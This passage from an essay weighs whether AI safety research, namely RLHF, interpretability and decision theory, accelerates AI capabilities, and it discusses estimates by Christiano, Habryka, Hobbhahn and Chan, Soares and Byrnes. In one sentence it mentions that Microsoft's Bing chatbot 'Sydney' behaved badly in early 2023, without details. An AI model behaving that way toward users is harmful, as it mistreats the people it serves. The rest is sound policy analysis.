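Christiano defended this work by arguing that researchers needed to solve basic problems before they could make much progress on harder ones, and that they would learn more about the method's failures by building it than by speculating. He also thought that other people would have developed the method anyway, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017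 and 2020. A speedup of 0.3% over those four years would have brought powerful AI about 4.4 days closer.

Christiano's critics thought the effect was much larger. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier model GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of its impact to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not realised how good language models had become. He expected them to realise this soon anyway.

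Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of 2–5%, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI and was worried about a race between Microsoft and Google.

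Using Christiano's value for C, if the human-feedback work brought powerful AI four days closer, it would have to advance safety research by 40 days to break even. If it caused half of a 16-week acceleration, it would have to advance safety research by 80 weeks, about a year and a half. That is a lot to expect from one research programme, but perhaps not impossible for a method that made later safety experiments practical. Christiano would also use a lower C for this period, because much less was happening in 2018 that an extra week could have helped.

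Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unworkable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If they were right, human feedback was harder to replace than Christiano thought. But the evidence about Sydney's training was indirect, and a better-supervised version might have done well.

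Publication may not have been the main source of harm in this case. OpenAI developed the method and also built ChatGPT, so keeping the papers secret would not have prevented ChatGPT's release, though it might have slowed OpenAI's competitors. Christiano thought the stronger criticism was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research is a closer comparison to theory because its immediate product is understanding. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan examined whether researchers should publish it and concluded that there was no general answer.

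Hobbhahn and Chan described several ways in which interpretability research could advance capabilities. A finding might directly improve a network, though they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. A finding might also inspire other research. Two papers on capabilities had cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a main motivation, and the researchers who wrote them confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan. Induction heads are parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text. Better interpretability tools could also help engineers see more quickly whether a change to a network had worked.

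Hobbhahn and Chan warned that the effect so far might be small only because the tools were still poor. They expected methods that were more useful for safety to be more useful for capabilities too, and they thought a few findings would account for most of the effect. An author who had safely published five minor results should therefore not assume that a major one would be safe. They recommended sharing a result with a small trusted group first if it had high potential for capabilities, and publishing it widely if it had little. For example, one more instance of a known pattern inside a network would carry very little risk.

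Nate Soares took a stricter view in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported the research but wanted researchers to keep it closed if their understanding could significantly advance capabilities. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. This would allow more outside review than secrecy within one institute, but results would also be more likely to leak.

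There were reasons to doubt that interpretability research would succeed well enough to be dangerous. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a common belief that the best neural networks can't be interpretable, because quality and interpretability conflict. If that were true, making a network easier to understand would usually make it less capable. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* gives the opposing argument, that models people don't understand are harder to use and improve.

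By July 2025 Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. This makes the most dangerous version of success look less likely, at least for now. Partial success can still be useful outside safety. In his essay, Amodei wrote that interpretability could help scientists understand the patterns that AI systems find in DNA and proteins. Such uses would make existing systems more valuable, but they don't show that interpretability has helped anyone build much stronger ones.

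### How far the two cases apply to proofs

Human feedback is a method engineers can run, so its history is more relevant to a proof that comes with a practical algorithm than to an abstract theorem. A fast method for checking an AI's changes to its own code could move from a safety team to a product team, as human feedback did, perhaps before the company published anything.

The induction-heads example applies more directly, because a theorem could also inspire capabilities work without providing a method. Published follow-up work on reflective decision-making has stayed mostly within theory. This suggests little spillover, but it doesn't rule out one very harmful result.

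Byrnes also argued against relying too much on tests with existing systems. He was responding to a proposal that researchers should call an idea dangerous only if they had strong evidence that it improved real machine-learning systems at scale. He argued that early rockets would have failed such a test because they performed far worse than aeroplanes until engineers developed the missing parts. He was most worried about theoretical neuroscience, where a discovery could be one piece of a design for powerful AI and do nothing impressive by itself. A theorem about self-trust might be such a piece.

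But Byrnes, like some of Leake's critics, thought that ideas usually attract little attention if nobody has shown that they work. A theorem's obscurity makes its danger hard to test, but also makes an unsafe project less likely to use it soon.

A theorem may also be worth less to safety than the average paper, which makes a small spillover matter more. Suppose a theorem is worth a twentieth as much to safety as the average paper and has a spillover of 1%. If A is 10% and C is 10, the harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2, or 20% of the benefit. The harm would equal the benefit at a spillover of 5%, compared with 100% for a paper of average value.

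Christiano suspected that many people who call safety research harmful mainly believe that it doesn't work. He thought they should say so directly, since useless research would be a mistake even if it didn't affect capabilities. Likewise, if theory about reflective decision-making is useless to careful builders, keeping it secret will not make it worth doing. But a very small spillover into capabilities is a weak reason to withhold the theory from those builders if it could prevent a disaster that ordinary testing would miss.
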